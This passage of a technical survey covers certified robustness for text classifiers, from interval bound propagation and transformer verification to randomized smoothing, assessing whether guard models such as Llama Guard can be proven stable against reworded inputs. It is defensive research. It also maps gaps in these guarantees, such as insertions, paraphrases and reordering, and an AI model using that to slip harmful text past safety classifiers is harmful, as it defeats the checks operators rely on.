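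That loss of accuracy has a structural cause. IBP is exact on two linear layers only if no effects cancel, which severely restricts what the layers can compute. If no weight is zero and the combined table W₂W₁ has 100 rows and 100 columns, training can freely choose the signs of only 199 of its 10,000 entries. Mao and colleagues note that training with more precise bounding methods usually gives worse results, apparently because the training problem becomes harder to solve. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) report in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that the best certified training methods for images still rely on IBP, and that the resulting networks still perform far worse on unaltered data than normally trained ones.

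### Film reviews

Jia and colleagues tested certified training on classifying IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. They compared it with normal training and with data augmentation, which adds four randomly reworded copies of each review to the training data. They searched for damaging rewrites with a genetic search, which keeps a pool of altered reviews and repeatedly changes and combines them. The table lists certified accuracy followed by attack accuracy, in per cent, on 1,000 test reviews. The bag-of-words model averages the word vectors.

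| Training | Bag of words | CNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.8 to 9.6 | 0.1 to 7.9 | 0.0 to 6.9 |
| Data augmentation | 3.5 to 34.6 | 0.3 to 35.2 | 0.0 to 33.0 |
| Certified | 68.9 to 70.5 | 74.2 to 75.0 | 63.0 to 64.7 |

The worst-case accuracy lies between the two numbers in each cell. For the CNN with certified training, it is known to within a percentage point, even though the median review has 10³¹ versions. For the CNN with data augmentation, it could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%.

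Training this way lowered the CNN's accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%. The CNN also classified only 86% of its own training reviews correctly, and making it deeper or wider didn't help, so the problem was probably not a lack of capacity. Each pass through the training data took two to four times as long. Certifying 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the genetic search took more than 3 hours.

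Confidence also predicted stability better after certified training. The normally trained CNN had originally been more than 70% confident in 92% of the correct decisions that the search overturned. For the CNN with certified training, the figure was 14%.

The results were similar on SNLI, a dataset for classifying whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The adversary could change only the second sentence. Compared with normal training, certified training raised a bag-of-words model's certified accuracy from 2.3% to 72.7% and its accuracy under attack from 40.5% to 75.0%, but lowered its ordinary accuracy from 83% to 79%.

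### A limit on the number of changes

Huang and colleagues limited the adversary to at most δ changes, which could be either synonym swaps or typos that replace a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. A box around every position would ignore the limit, because it allows all positions to change at once. They therefore used a different starting shape. Let x₀ stand for the vectors of the original text, joined end to end, and p₁, …, p_M for those of all the texts with exactly one change. The corners of the shape are x₀ itself and the points

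x₀ + δ(pₘ − x₀), for m = 1, …, M

Each of these points scales up one change by a factor of δ. A text with δ changes is the average of the δ matching corners, so it lies inside the shape, as does any text with fewer changes. The method runs every corner through the first layer, records the lowest and highest value of each output, and applies the usual interval rules to the remaining layers.

The perturbation sets were small enough that Huang and colleagues could often test every member to find the exact worst-case accuracy. The table shows their results, in per cent, for short film-review sentences with up to three changes. The attack is HotFlip, which uses the network's gradients to choose changes.

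| Change and training | Unaltered | Under attack | All versions tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, normal | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 |
| Typos, trained on attacks | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 |
| Typos, certified | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| Synonyms, normal | 84.8 | 71.3 | 69.8 |
| Synonyms, trained on attacks | 85.0 | 76.8 | 74.6 |
| Synonyms, certified | 81.7 | 77.2 | 76.5 |

The network trained on attacks had 74.9% accuracy against typos chosen by HotFlip, but its true worst-case accuracy, found by trying every version, was 25.8%. Training had made it resistant to HotFlip, but many errors remained that HotFlip missed. Testing a safety classifier with the same attack its developers trained against could overestimate its robustness in the same way.

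For synonyms, certified training improved worst-case accuracy by only 1.9 points over training on attacks and lost 3.3 points on unaltered text. This is probably because the sets of possible rewrites are small. No sentence had more than 5,136 versions with up to three synonym swaps, compared with about 1.4 million for typos. With sets this small, an operator can run the classifier on every version instead of using IBP. This gives an exact answer, works for any classifier and requires no retraining. The twenty-word message with four substitutes per word has 76,081 versions with up to three swaps, which takes a lot of compute for live traffic but is feasible for an audit.

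### What the certificates cover

A certificate from Jia and colleagues' method covers every combination of the listed substitutions, but not reordering, insertion or deletion. A synonym missing from the list is covered only if its vector falls inside the box.

These gaps come largely from the need for a fixed box at each position. Inserting a word shifts every later word by one place, so each later box must also contain the previous word and its substitutes. Boxes that large soon include very different texts. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) explains why dropping the synonym lists is even worse. If any word can replace any other at any position, every position gets the same box, which spans the whole vocabulary. IBP then gives the same limits for all texts of the same length, so it can certify one of them only if the classifier gives them all the same decision.

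Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, made some progress with insertion by certifying small recurrent networks against filler of any length in front of a review. When the filler was one neutral word repeated any number of times, and the review's words could also vary within their synonym boxes, the method certified that two types of network would keep their predictions on 75.7% and 85.5% of reviews. It certified no reviews when the filler could be any sequence of words from a set of 8 or 64.

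Xie and Alanwar also point out that such proofs assume exact arithmetic, while computers round. They repeated most of their calculations with all bounds rounded outwards, which keeps rounding errors in the calculation from producing a false certificate. The certificates still don't strictly apply to a deployed network that rounds differently.

### Toxicity and safety classifiers

The published use of synonym IBP closest to a safety classifier is in *Does Robustness Improve Fairness?* by Pruksachatkun, Krishna and colleagues (2021). They trained a CNN on Jigsaw Toxicity, a public collection of online comments, to see whether certified training would make it treat comments about different groups more equally. Certified accuracy rose from 27.0% to 93.4%. AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, fell from 0.957 to 0.913.

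The certified accuracy of 93.4% is only slightly above the roughly 92% that a classifier would get by labelling every comment non-toxic, since only about 8% of the comments in the public training data are toxic. Pruksachatkun and colleagues report one figure for all comments together. The AUC shows that the classifier still ranks comments much better than chance, but neither number measures how many toxic comments it flags with a certificate. The sum of the differences in false-alarm rates between groups also fell from 0.197 to 0.005. This could mean that the classifier became fairer, or that it flagged few harmless comments because it flagged few comments of any kind.

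The comments were also short, with a median of 34 words, which probably helped. Certified accuracy reached only 70.2% on a task of identifying people's occupations from biographies, which had a median of 72 words.

In other work on toxic comments, *RNN-Guard* (2023) certifies small recurrent networks against shifts in the word embeddings, without a synonym list. Kezins and colleagues apply the interval rule for linear layers to larger safety classifiers, but only to the last layer, so their result covers regions of internal vectors, not lists of rewrites.

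Research on word substitution continues, mostly on small models. *S-GBT* (2026) trains networks so that their gradients vary less when the input changes. In Xie and Alanwar's experiments on IMDB, with synonym lists similar to Jia and colleagues', normally trained networks again received no certificates. One of their networks with certified training classified 83.7% of unaltered reviews correctly and had certificates for about 75%. It had two layers, represented each word with 64 numbers, and was not pretrained on other text. Its results are only slightly better than the first ones on IMDB, from seven years earlier.

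No one appears to have published an IBP certification of a guard model built on a large language model against a synonym table. An operator couldn't just run the calculation on an existing guard model, because IBP certifies almost no decisions by normally trained networks, even tiny ones. The operator would need certified training, which would have to change the weights of a model with billions of parameters, and IBP's bounds tend to widen with every layer.

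Another difficulty is that a synonym may have more tokens than the word it replaces. A single swap can then shift the position of every later token, which the fixed boxes don't allow.

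## How provable bounds loosen in deeper transformers

Guard models built on language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each layer first combines information from different positions in the text (self-attention), then processes each position separately. Llama Guard has 32 of these layers, and a deterministic proof about one of its decisions would have to carry bounds through all of them. Experiments on networks of one to six layers suggest that the bounds would be very loose by the last layer.

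### Why attention is hard to bound

For the token at each position i, self-attention computes a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, all of them vectors. It then calculates

score: sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d
weight: pᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(sᵢₗ)
output: yᵢ = Σⱼ pᵢⱼ vⱼ

where d is the number of entries in a query. The weight pᵢⱼ determines how much position i takes from position j. A layer usually runs several copies of this calculation, called heads, each with its own parameters.

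A linear layer multiplies uncertain numbers by fixed ones, but an attention score multiplies queries by keys, and both can change with the wording. The IBP rule for softmax gives correct limits for each attention weight separately, but the weights can't all reach their upper limits together because they must add up to 1. The output then multiplies these uncertain weights by uncertain values. A single changed word affects the output at every position that attends to it, so from the second layer on, nearly all queries, keys and values can be uncertain.

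Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, traces the difficulty to the score rather than the softmax. The analysis concerns one head, one position i and one weighted sum of the output, such as the head's direct contribution to the gap between two logits. Suppose that every word has a short list of substitutes. Fix the word at position i, which fixes the query, and let hⱼ be the result if position j received all the weight. The result can reach a level λ exactly when some choice of the other words gives

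Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ)(hⱼ − λ) ≥ 0

Each term depends on only one of those words, so one can choose the best word at each position separately and then adjust λ until the largest possible sum is zero. Repeating this for every word allowed at position i gives the exact worst case. For the twenty-word message with four substitutes per word and one token per word, this requires computing 480 scores instead of checking 95 trillion texts.

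This shortcut works only in the first layer. In the second, the vector at a single position can depend on all twenty words, so it has up to 95 trillion possible values. The vectors at different positions also vary together. Verification methods therefore enclose the possible vectors in a continuous region, such as a box. Ataei proves that finding the worst case over a box is NP-hard even with two tokens, so there is probably no fast algorithm that solves every case. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee an answer within 1/200 of the output's range once a score can vary by between about 1.1 and 2. These theorems concern the hardest possible heads, and those in a particular trained model may be easier.

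### Keeping track of shared inputs

IBP discards information about how each number depends on the inputs. Linear relaxation keeps some of it by bounding each number above and below with linear functions of the input. For the tiny network in the previous section, which computed ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), IBP put the score between 0 and 3. Linear relaxation keeps the formulas x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, subtracts the second from the first to get 2x₂, and only then applies the limits on x₂, 0.5 and 1. This gives the exact range, 1 to 2.

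Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, extended this approach to transformers, which no earlier verification method could handle. Their main addition was a way to bound products. If x lies between a and A, and y lies between b and B, then (x − a)(y − b) and (x − a)(B − y) can't be negative. Multiplying these out gives

xy ≥ bx + ay − ab
xy ≤ Bx + ay − aB

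The right-hand sides are planes, one below the product and one above it. Shi and colleagues proved that no other bounding plane leaves less volume between itself and the product.

For example, let x = 2 + z and y = 2 − z, where z is an input between −1 and 1. The product is 4 − z², which lies between 3 and 4. IBP uses only the ranges of x and y, which are both 1 to 3, so it bounds the product between 1 and 9. The lower plane, x + y − 1, equals 3 because z cancels. The upper plane, 3x + y − 3, equals 5 + 2z, which is at most 7. Linear relaxation therefore gives 3 to 7, half the width of the IBP range but still four times the true width.

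The upper plane exceeds the product by (x − a)(B − y). This error is zero if either factor is fixed, and its maximum quadruples if both ranges double in width. When only one word changes, nearly all of the first layer's scores are built from products with at least one fixed factor, so the bounds on these scores are exact. In the second layer, both factors usually vary. The resulting errors widen the ranges that enter the third layer, which makes the errors there even larger. This feedback is probably a large part of why depth loosens the bounds so much.

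The softmax adds more error. Shi and colleagues bound the exponential by a straight line above and a tangent below, add up these bounds, bound the reciprocal of the sum in a similar way, and apply the product planes again.

Computation is another constraint. Tracing every number back to the input through all the layers gives the tightest bounds, but in attention this requires a separate table of coefficients for each pair of positions. Shi and colleagues instead carried the formulas forward through attention and traced them backward elsewhere. On small test networks for Yelp reviews, this reduced the time from 140 to 26 seconds and lowered the average certified radius only from 0.947 to 0.946.

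### From one layer to three

Shi and colleagues tested sentiment classifiers on Yelp reviews and on SST, a collection of sentences from film reviews. They let one word's vector move anywhere within a ball and searched for the largest radius at which they could certify the decision. For comparison, they tried every word in the vocabulary at the same position and recorded the distance to the nearest one that changed the label. The table shows averages over ten sentences of at most 32 words, using straight-line distance (the ℓ2 norm).

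| Data and layers | IBP radius | Linear relaxation radius | Nearest label-changing word | Linear radius as share of that distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.483 | 1.005 | 48% |
| Yelp, 2 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 | 1.103 | 14% |
| Yelp, 3 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.072 | 1.090 | 7% |
| SST, 1 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.454 | 0.658 | 69% |
| SST, 2 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.315 | 0.628 | 50% |
| SST, 3 | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.173 | 0.590 | 29% |

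Each added layer shrank the radius certified by IBP by a factor of about 300 to 1,400, but shrank the radius certified by linear relaxation by a factor of only 1.4 to 3.2. With three layers on Yelp, linear relaxation's certified radius was 100 million times larger than IBP's.

The networks' accuracy and the distance to the nearest label-changing word hardly changed with depth, so the deeper networks were not obviously more fragile. However, the shares in the last column may make the bounds look looser than they are. A ball contains many vectors that match no word, and some of them may change the decision at a smaller radius than any real word does. In that case, no sound method could certify a radius that reaches the nearest label-changing word.

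Changing two words at once made certification harder. On Yelp sentences of at most 16 words, the average certified radius for each of the two words fell from 0.290 in a one-layer transformer to 0.035 in a three-layer one.

These results also depend on a simplified form of layer normalization, which normally subtracts the mean of a token's numbers and divides by their standard deviation. Shi and colleagues removed the division. When they put it back, the certified radius on Yelp fell to 0.13% of the distance to the nearest label-changing word with one layer, and to 0.016% with two. The bounds loosen because the standard deviation depends on squares, and the linear lower bound on a square is zero whenever the number being squared might be zero. The lower bound on the standard deviation can then be tiny, which makes the upper bound on the result of dividing by it very large.

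Ataei describes a related loss of tightness. Within a ball, one number can move by the full radius only if the others stay fixed. A method that bounds each number's square separately therefore adds up maxima that can't occur together. For GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 768 numbers per token, this overstates the quadratic part of the variance by a factor of 767.

Removing the division lowered accuracy only slightly in Shi and colleagues' tests (91.5% instead of 91.7% for a one-layer model on Yelp), so the developer of a new small classifier could do the same. Removing it from an existing guard model is harder, because the remaining weights were trained with it. The Llama models, for instance, have a similar division before each attention step. Shi and colleagues didn't test BERT, a widely used pretrained transformer, because they considered such models too hard to bound tightly with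 the methods of the time.

### Tighter methods since 2020

*Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) presented DeepT, which replaces the planes with zonotopes. A zonotope writes each uncertain number as a fixed centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, each of which usually lies between −1 and 1. In the example above, x and y share the unknown z. A zonotope method can expand their product to 4 − z² and get the exact range, because z² lies between 0 and 1. In a real attention layer, the numbers depend on many unknowns, and their products have too many terms for the method to keep them all.

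With this method, Bonaert and colleagues certified radii that were on average 28 times larger than the best earlier ones. They also certified transformers on long sequences in which any word could be replaced by any of its synonyms, which is much closer to rewriting than moving one vector within a ball is. Checking every version of those sequences would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long as certifying them. Because that is still feasible, the sequences must have had far fewer versions than the median film review in Jia and colleagues' tests, which had 10³¹.

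Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, returned to planes and added a second pair:

xy ≥ Bx + Ay − AB
xy ≤ bx + Ay − Ab

Neither pair of planes is always better, but they can be combined. A weighted average of two upper planes is still an upper bound, and a weighted average of two lower planes is still a lower bound, so each product can have its own mixing weight α between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues adjust these weights step by step, much as one trains a network, to get the best bound on the final decision. In the example, the second upper plane is x + 3y − 3 = 5 − 2z, which also reaches 7. An equal mixture of the two upper planes is 5 for every z, so the range shrinks from 3–7 to 3–5.

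No choice of planes can do better here. An upper plane must be at least 9 where x and y are both 3 and at least 1 where both are 1, so it must be at least 5 at the midpoint, where the product is 4. Ataei generalises this argument to show that methods which bound one operation at a time lose precision at second order, and that no choice of slopes can avoid the loss for a single layer. Better search can therefore tighten such bounds only up to a point.

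Liu and colleagues tested ten models on 1,400 tasks, each of which allowed only one word's vector to change. The models were transformers with one, two, three or six layers, again without the division in layer normalization, and TinyBERT, a four-layer compressed version of BERT. The search certified a radius up to 3.6 times that of Shi and colleagues' method with six layers, and up to about 2.7 times with TinyBERT, but the methods performed about equally well with one layer. For six layers on SST, the search took 16 minutes on average, compared with 11 seconds for the older method.

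Gains were smaller in a separate test on a three-layer model with the radius fixed. The search improved the lower bound on the decision margin by an average of 0.5%, a tighter treatment of the softmax by 1.2%, and both together by 1.6%. Liu and colleagues did not compare their method with DeepT, so the factor of 3.6 doesn't measure progress since 2021.

Another option is to replace softmax in the attention layers with sparsemax. Sparsemax is piecewise linear, and a general-purpose solver can find the exact worst case for a transformer that uses it. According to Liu and colleagues, this exact method scales less well than approximate ones. A guard model that uses softmax would also need retraining.

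*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) keeps the softmax and solves one part of the problem exactly. It bounds the weighted average of the positions' values when each value is a fixed number and each score has known limits. The average is lowest when the positions with the smallest values have their highest scores and all the others have their lowest. Once the n positions are sorted by value, there are only n + 1 cases to check instead of 2ⁿ. No sound method that uses only the score limits and the fixed values can give a tighter bound.

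Rezazadeh and Davoodi tested only models with a single attention block. On artificial data, they certified 18% of cases with 4 tokens, 5.3% with 8, 0.7% with 16 and none with 32 or more. Much of this fall occurred because the models' decisions were closer in longer texts, not because the bounds were looser. The average margin left after the strongest attack shrank from 0.25 with 4 tokens to 0.07 with 32, while the gap between the attack and the proof grew only from 0.46 to 0.53. In their tests on telling handwritten zeros from ones, the certified share was higher with 49 tokens (92.5%) than with 16 (77.8%) for the same size of pixel change. The effect of text length is therefore less clear than the effect of depth.

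Ataei treats a whole attention head as one optimisation problem, which avoids some of the loss from separate bounds. On heads from GPT-2 small, the bounds were typically 4 to 20 times tighter than those from linear relaxation. When every token vector could move by 0.1% of its length, the error was always at most 10% of the range over which the output could move. At 1%, the error stayed within that limit in only 37% of cases. The calculation took a median of 22 seconds for a position that attends to 5 tokens and 382 seconds for one that attends to 13. GPT-2 small has 144 heads in 12 layers, and Ataei bounded each head separately, without combining the results into a proof about the model's final output.

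### From TinyBERT to a guard model

The four-layer TinyBERT has about 14.5 million parameters, while many guard models have between one and nine billion. Llama Guard has seven billion, about 480 times as many as TinyBERT, and it has eight times as many layers. Its input may be a whole conversation rather than one sentence.

Bounds loosen in larger models because these models usually have more layers, in which errors build up, and more numbers per token. A method may add together the separate maxima of these numbers. A seven-billion-parameter Llama model has 4,096 numbers per token, compared with 312 in TinyBERT. A higher parameter count makes every bound take more computation, but does not by itself make the bounds looser.

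Shi and colleagues' results give only three points per dataset, too few to extrapolate reliably to 32 layers. If the SST trend continued to that depth, linear relaxation would certify about one millionth of the distance to the nearest label-changing word. The Yelp trend gives a share roughly 20 million times smaller. Both estimates are so low that the certificate would be useless even if they were off by a large factor. Certifying a larger ball would still leave the embedding gap, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

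These depth experiments are strong evidence that current deterministic methods would certify almost nothing useful about an existing guard model. They do not show that such proofs are impossible, because the networks tested were small and had not been trained to have tight bounds.

Certified training is the most obvious way to try to tighten the bounds. In Jia and colleagues' experiments with small networks, it raised the share of reviews with certificates from almost none to most, so much of the looseness came from weights that training could change. It may also help with deeper transformers. Ataei suggests using a formula for the certificate's error as a training penalty, which would favour heads that are easier to certify. However, certified training tends to lower ordinary accuracy, and a guard model could lose abilities it relies on from expensive pretraining.

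One could also build the network from layers with a known limit on how much they amplify changes. A network has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by a distance r never moves its output by more than Lr. Let g be the logit gap between "unsafe" and "safe", and t the threshold on the harm score. The decision is then stable whenever

L r < |g − log(t/(1 − t))|

Setting r = √(Σ rᵢ²) covers a synonym table, where rᵢ is the largest distance the word at position i can move. The check is very fast, but r grows with the length of the text. If each of 100 words can move by up to 0.5, r is 5.

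Each layer's Lipschitz constant limits how much the layer can amplify a change in its input, and the constants of successive layers multiply. Thirty-two layers with a constant of 1.2 each have a combined limit of about 340, while layers with a constant of 1 have a combined limit of 1 at any depth. Ordinary attention has no finite constant over all possible inputs, because its scores multiply vectors that can be arbitrarily large. A designer would have to replace it or restrict its inputs to get a finite limit. A network that can't amplify small differences may also struggle to recognise when one word makes a request harmful.

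A smaller classifier may be more practical. An operator could train a network of one to three layers to detect a single type of harm and have tight bounds, then run it beside a large guard model. If the system blocks any text that either classifier flags, a certificate that the small one flags every listed rewrite of a harmful text guarantees that they are all blocked, without any proof about the large model. However, the small classifier would add its own false alarms to those of the large one, and harmful texts that it misses would have no guarantee. Certifying that a harmless text always passes would still require proofs for both classifiers.

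## Statistical certificates from randomized smoothing over word changes

Randomized smoothing runs an existing classifier on many randomly altered copies of a message and returns the decision with the most votes. Its guarantee depends only on how the copies are altered and on the vote counts. It doesn't require bounds on the network's internal values, so it works for a network of any depth.

Suppose a user changes two words of a message. Many of the random copies of the new message could equally have come from the old one, and the classifier gives the same answer to identical copies. Only the remaining copies can shift the vote, and they can't overturn it if the original majority was large enough.

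The certificate applies only to the voting classifier, so an operator who deploys the original classifier without voting has no guarantee. The certificate is also statistical, because there are too many possible copies to classify them all and the operator has to estimate the votes from a sample. The certificate for each text therefore holds with a stated confidence, such as 99%.

### How far the vote can move

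*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) works out this limit for synonym swaps. It gives each word two lists. The first contains the synonyms that a user may swap in. The second, usually longer, contains the words used to make random copies. To make a copy, the method replaces every word independently with a random member of its second list, which may be the word itself.

Let q be the fraction of a word's second list that also appears on its synonym's second list. If "quickly" and "rapidly" each have ten words on their second lists, and nine of these appear on both, then q = 0.9. When a word has several permitted synonyms, the proof uses the one with the smallest overlap.

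Now suppose that the user changes k words. A copy of the original text could also be a copy of the new text only if every changed position happened to draw a shared word. The probability of that is the product of the k overlaps, so the share of copies that could not have come from the new text is

q_X = 1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × q_k

In the worst case, all of these copies voted for the winning class, and all the copies that take their place vote for the runner-up. The winner then loses q_X and the runner-up gains q_X. The decision is therefore stable whenever

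winner's share − runner-up's share > 2 q_X

For example, suppose the winner has 0.95 of the votes and the runner-up has 0.05, a gap of 0.90. If two words change and each has an overlap of 0.9, q_X = 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. Twice that is 0.38, which is less than the gap, so the text is certified. With ten such words, q_X = 0.65, and twice that is 1.30, which is more than the gap, so the text is not certified. At this gap, the certificate can cover at most 5 changed words if each overlap is 0.9, 11 if it is 0.95 and 59 if it is 0.99.

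Even a unanimous vote would raise the limit only from 5 changed words to 6, because a seventh would bring the product of the overlaps below one half. Ye and colleagues also proved that no better limit can be derived from the votes alone. For any given vote, they could construct a classifier that behaves as badly as the worst case allows.

Ye and colleagues drew 5,000 copies of each text and used a standard inequality to allow for sampling error at the 1% level. With two classes, this subtracts about 0.05 from the measured gap. In the example, the limit stays at 5 words for an overlap of 0.9 but falls from 11 to 10 for 0.95 and from 59 to 55 for 0.99.

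### Synonyms that the vote cannot tell apart

Ye and colleagues certified most IMDB film reviews against an adversary who could change every word at once, although by this arithmetic such long texts should be nearly impossible to certify. The reviews average about 231 words, and the product of 231 overlaps stays above one half only if the typical overlap exceeds 0.997.

They could do this because they built the second list by grouping each word with its synonyms, the synonyms' synonyms and so on. If the group had fewer than K words, with K usually 100, every member got the whole group as its second list. Two synonyms in such a group have identical lists, so their overlap is exactly 1. Swapping one for the other doesn't change the random copies, so the vote stays the same however the classifier behaves. Only words from larger groups, whose lists contain just their K nearest neighbours, use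 up any of the margin.

Much of the protection thus comes from hiding which word in a group the writer chose. The cap of K words stops SAFER from completely merging a huge group, such as the one in Jia and colleagues' table that contains both "good" and "bad". The table shows how a CNN's results on IMDB changed as K increased.

| K | Accuracy on unaltered reviews | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
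| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% |
| 50 | 88.48% | 77.32% |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% |

The gap between the two columns shrinks from 23 points to 2 as the lists get longer, because more swaps become invisible or nearly invisible. But the copies also become harder to understand, and at K = 1,000 the classifier gets a third of the unaltered reviews wrong.

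SAFER also worked with BERT, which was far too deep for IBP, and reached a certified accuracy of 87.35% on IMDB. A normally trained BERT classified 91% of unaltered reviews correctly, but only 20.1% after the TextFooler attack. On Amazon reviews with five possible labels, SAFER's certified accuracy with a CNN was only 24.92%, compared with the 14.00% that Ye and colleagues obtained with Jia and colleagues' IBP method.

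SAFER changes the text before the classifier splits it into tokens, so a synonym can have more tokens than the original word without affecting the proof. This also avoids a difficulty that IBP has with guard models. But the text must keep the same number of words in the same positions, so the certificate doesn't cover a paraphrase that reorders the sentence or adds a word.

### Adding noise to vectors instead of words

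SAFER needs a suitable list of random replacements for every word. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, avoided this by adding the noise inside the network. Their method, CISS, uses a shallow encoder to turn the text into a vector, makes many copies of the vector with Gaussian noise added, and classifies each copy with BERT. The researchers interpret the noise as a way to remove misleading cues, such as a reviewer's style, that an adversary could manipulate.

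The proof has two parts. IBP gives a distance R̂ that no combination of listed synonyms can exceed when it moves the encoder's output. Smoothing gives a distance R within which the vote can't change:

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the size of the noise, p is a lower bound on the winning label's share of the votes, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The text gets a certificate if R̂ ≤ R. With σ = 1 and p = 0.95, the swaps may move the vector by up to 1.64. IBP has to cover only the encoder, so its limits widen over just a few layers. Training penalises the encoder when R̂ comes too close to R.

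Zhao and colleagues allowed every word to change, taking synonyms from Jia and colleagues' table without the language-model check that removes unlikely swaps. CISS reached a certified accuracy of 90.58% on Yelp reviews and 76.45% on IMDB. A search for damaging swaps lowered its IMDB accuracy only to 78.29%, so its worst-case accuracy there is between 76.45% and 78.29%, apart from the small statistical risk that the certificates are wrong.

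The certificate covers the same kind of rewrites as SAFER's, so it doesn't cover free paraphrases either. Zhao and colleagues did test some paraphrases, using a program that changes a sentence's grammatical structure, and combined them with word swaps and irrelevant sentences. CISS scored 74.4% on IMDB under this attack, compared with 66.4% for SAFER. This is encouraging, but the paraphrases all came from one program.

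### Why the published figures do not form a ranking

SAFER's 87.35% on IMDB, against 76.45% for CISS, does not show that SAFER is better. When Zhao and colleagues ran SAFER on their own, harder synonym table, it scored 69.20%. Zhang, Hong and colleagues later reran both methods with BERT at three noise levels in *Text-CRS* (2023). The table gives certified accuracy on IMDB, in per cent, by who ran the test.

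| Method | Ye and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP with a CNN | 79.7 | 68.6 | not tested |
| SAFER with BERT | 87.4 | 69.2 | 75.8 to 86.4 |
| CISS with BERT | not tested | 76.5 | 82.4 to 84.8 |

The same method's results on reviews from the same collection can differ by 18 points. The ranking of the methods also varies between tests. CISS beat SAFER by 7 points in Zhao and colleagues' test, but SAFER was slightly ahead at two of Zhang and colleagues' three noise levels. The main reason is probably the synonym table, but the tests also used different confidence levels and samples of reviews.

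### Reordering, inserting and deleting words

Zhang and colleagues wanted certificates for more than synonyms. Text-CRS uses a different kind of noise for each of four operations:

- For synonym swaps, it draws close synonyms more often than distant ones. The certified radius is a budget in which swapping in a word's fourth-closest synonym costs four units. A radius of 200 would let every word in a 50-word text change to any of its four closest synonyms.
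- For reordering, it shuffles words within groups, and the radius limits the total number of places by which all the words move.
- For insertions, it shuffles the whole text and adds Gaussian noise to the word vectors. The radius is a distance between vectors.
- For deletions, it shuffles the whole text and blanks out random words. The radius is a number of words, so a radius of 2 covers the removal of any two.

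With BERT and low noise, certified accuracy on IMDB was 89.6% for synonyms, 92.2% for reordering, 90.8% for insertions and 91.4% for deletions. An ordinary BERT classified 91.5% of unaltered reviews correctly. The certified figures overstate robustness because they don't require a minimum radius. The procedure returns a certificate whenever one class gets more than half of the votes, and some certificates may be too small to cover a single changed word.

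The radii for insertion are particularly small. Zhang and colleagues estimate that with BERT, a radius of 2 covers about 53% of random insertions drawn from the five nearest words in the vector space and 11% of those drawn from the 50 nearest. An added sentence on a different topic would be far outside that radius.

The Text-CRS proof for synonyms orders a word's synonyms along a line and treats a swap as a shift along that line. But after a swap, the classifier would draw its random copies from the new word's own synonym list, which may have different members in a different order. SAFER's overlaps account for this difference, but the Text-CRS proof does not appear to, so its synonym figures deserve some caution.

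In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) criticised the limits on word movement. If someone deletes the first word of a 50-word text, the method represents this as moving a blank from the start to the end. The blank moves 49 places and the other 49 words move one place each, for a total of 98, but the reordering radius can't exceed the text's length of 50. They concluded that for texts of more than two words, the insertion and deletion certificates don't cover even one arbitrary edit.

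This conclusion follows from the published formula, which may be too pessimistic. If the method really shuffles the whole text at random, every ordering of the same words produces the same random copies, so the vote can't depend on word order. Zhang and colleagues use this fact in one of their proofs. This would rescue the certificates, but the classifier couldn't distinguish "Pat loves Chris" from "Chris loves Pat". That may not matter much for judging film reviews, but a safety classifier sometimes has to know who is threatening whom.

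### Edit distance by random deletion

CERT-ED makes each copy of a text by deleting each word independently with a fixed probability p and keeping the rest in order. The certificate covers every text within r edits of the original, where each edit inserts, deletes or replaces one word.

Deletion alone is enough because it can remove the differences between two texts. Suppose that a user replaces r words. Whenever a random copy happens to lose all r of those positions, the original and the altered text leave the same words behind. This happens with probability pʳ, which plays the same role as the product of overlaps in SAFER. Huang, Marchant and colleagues proved that replacing words is the worst case among all mixtures of r edits, and obtained

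r = ⌊log_p((2 + runner-up's share − winner's share) / 2)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. With votes of 0.95 and 0.05 and a deletion probability of 0.9, the fraction is (2 + 0.05 − 0.95)/2 = 0.55. The logarithm of 0.55 to the base 0.9 is 5.67, so the certificate covers any 5 edits. SAFER gave the same answer for an overlap of 0.9, since the two formulas are equivalent for substitutions.

A larger radius requires deleting more words. The table shows the accuracy of RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer similar to BERT, followed by the median certified radius in words. The numbers in the headings are average text lengths.

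| Words deleted | News topics (38) | Film reviews (231) | Spam (228) | Satirical news (385) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.8%, 0 | 94.3%, 0 | 98.2%, 0 | 95.0%, 0 |
| 80% | 93.3%, 2 | 89.6%, 1 | 97.8%, 3 | 95.6%, 2 |
| 90% | 91.7%, 3 | 88.3%, 2 | 97.8%, 6 | 93.2%, 5 |
| 95% | 87.8%, 3 | 85.6%, 3 | 97.8%, 10 | 92.1%, 8 |
| 99% | 25.1%, 0 | 68.0%, 6 | 84.2%, 25 | 85.8%, 16 |

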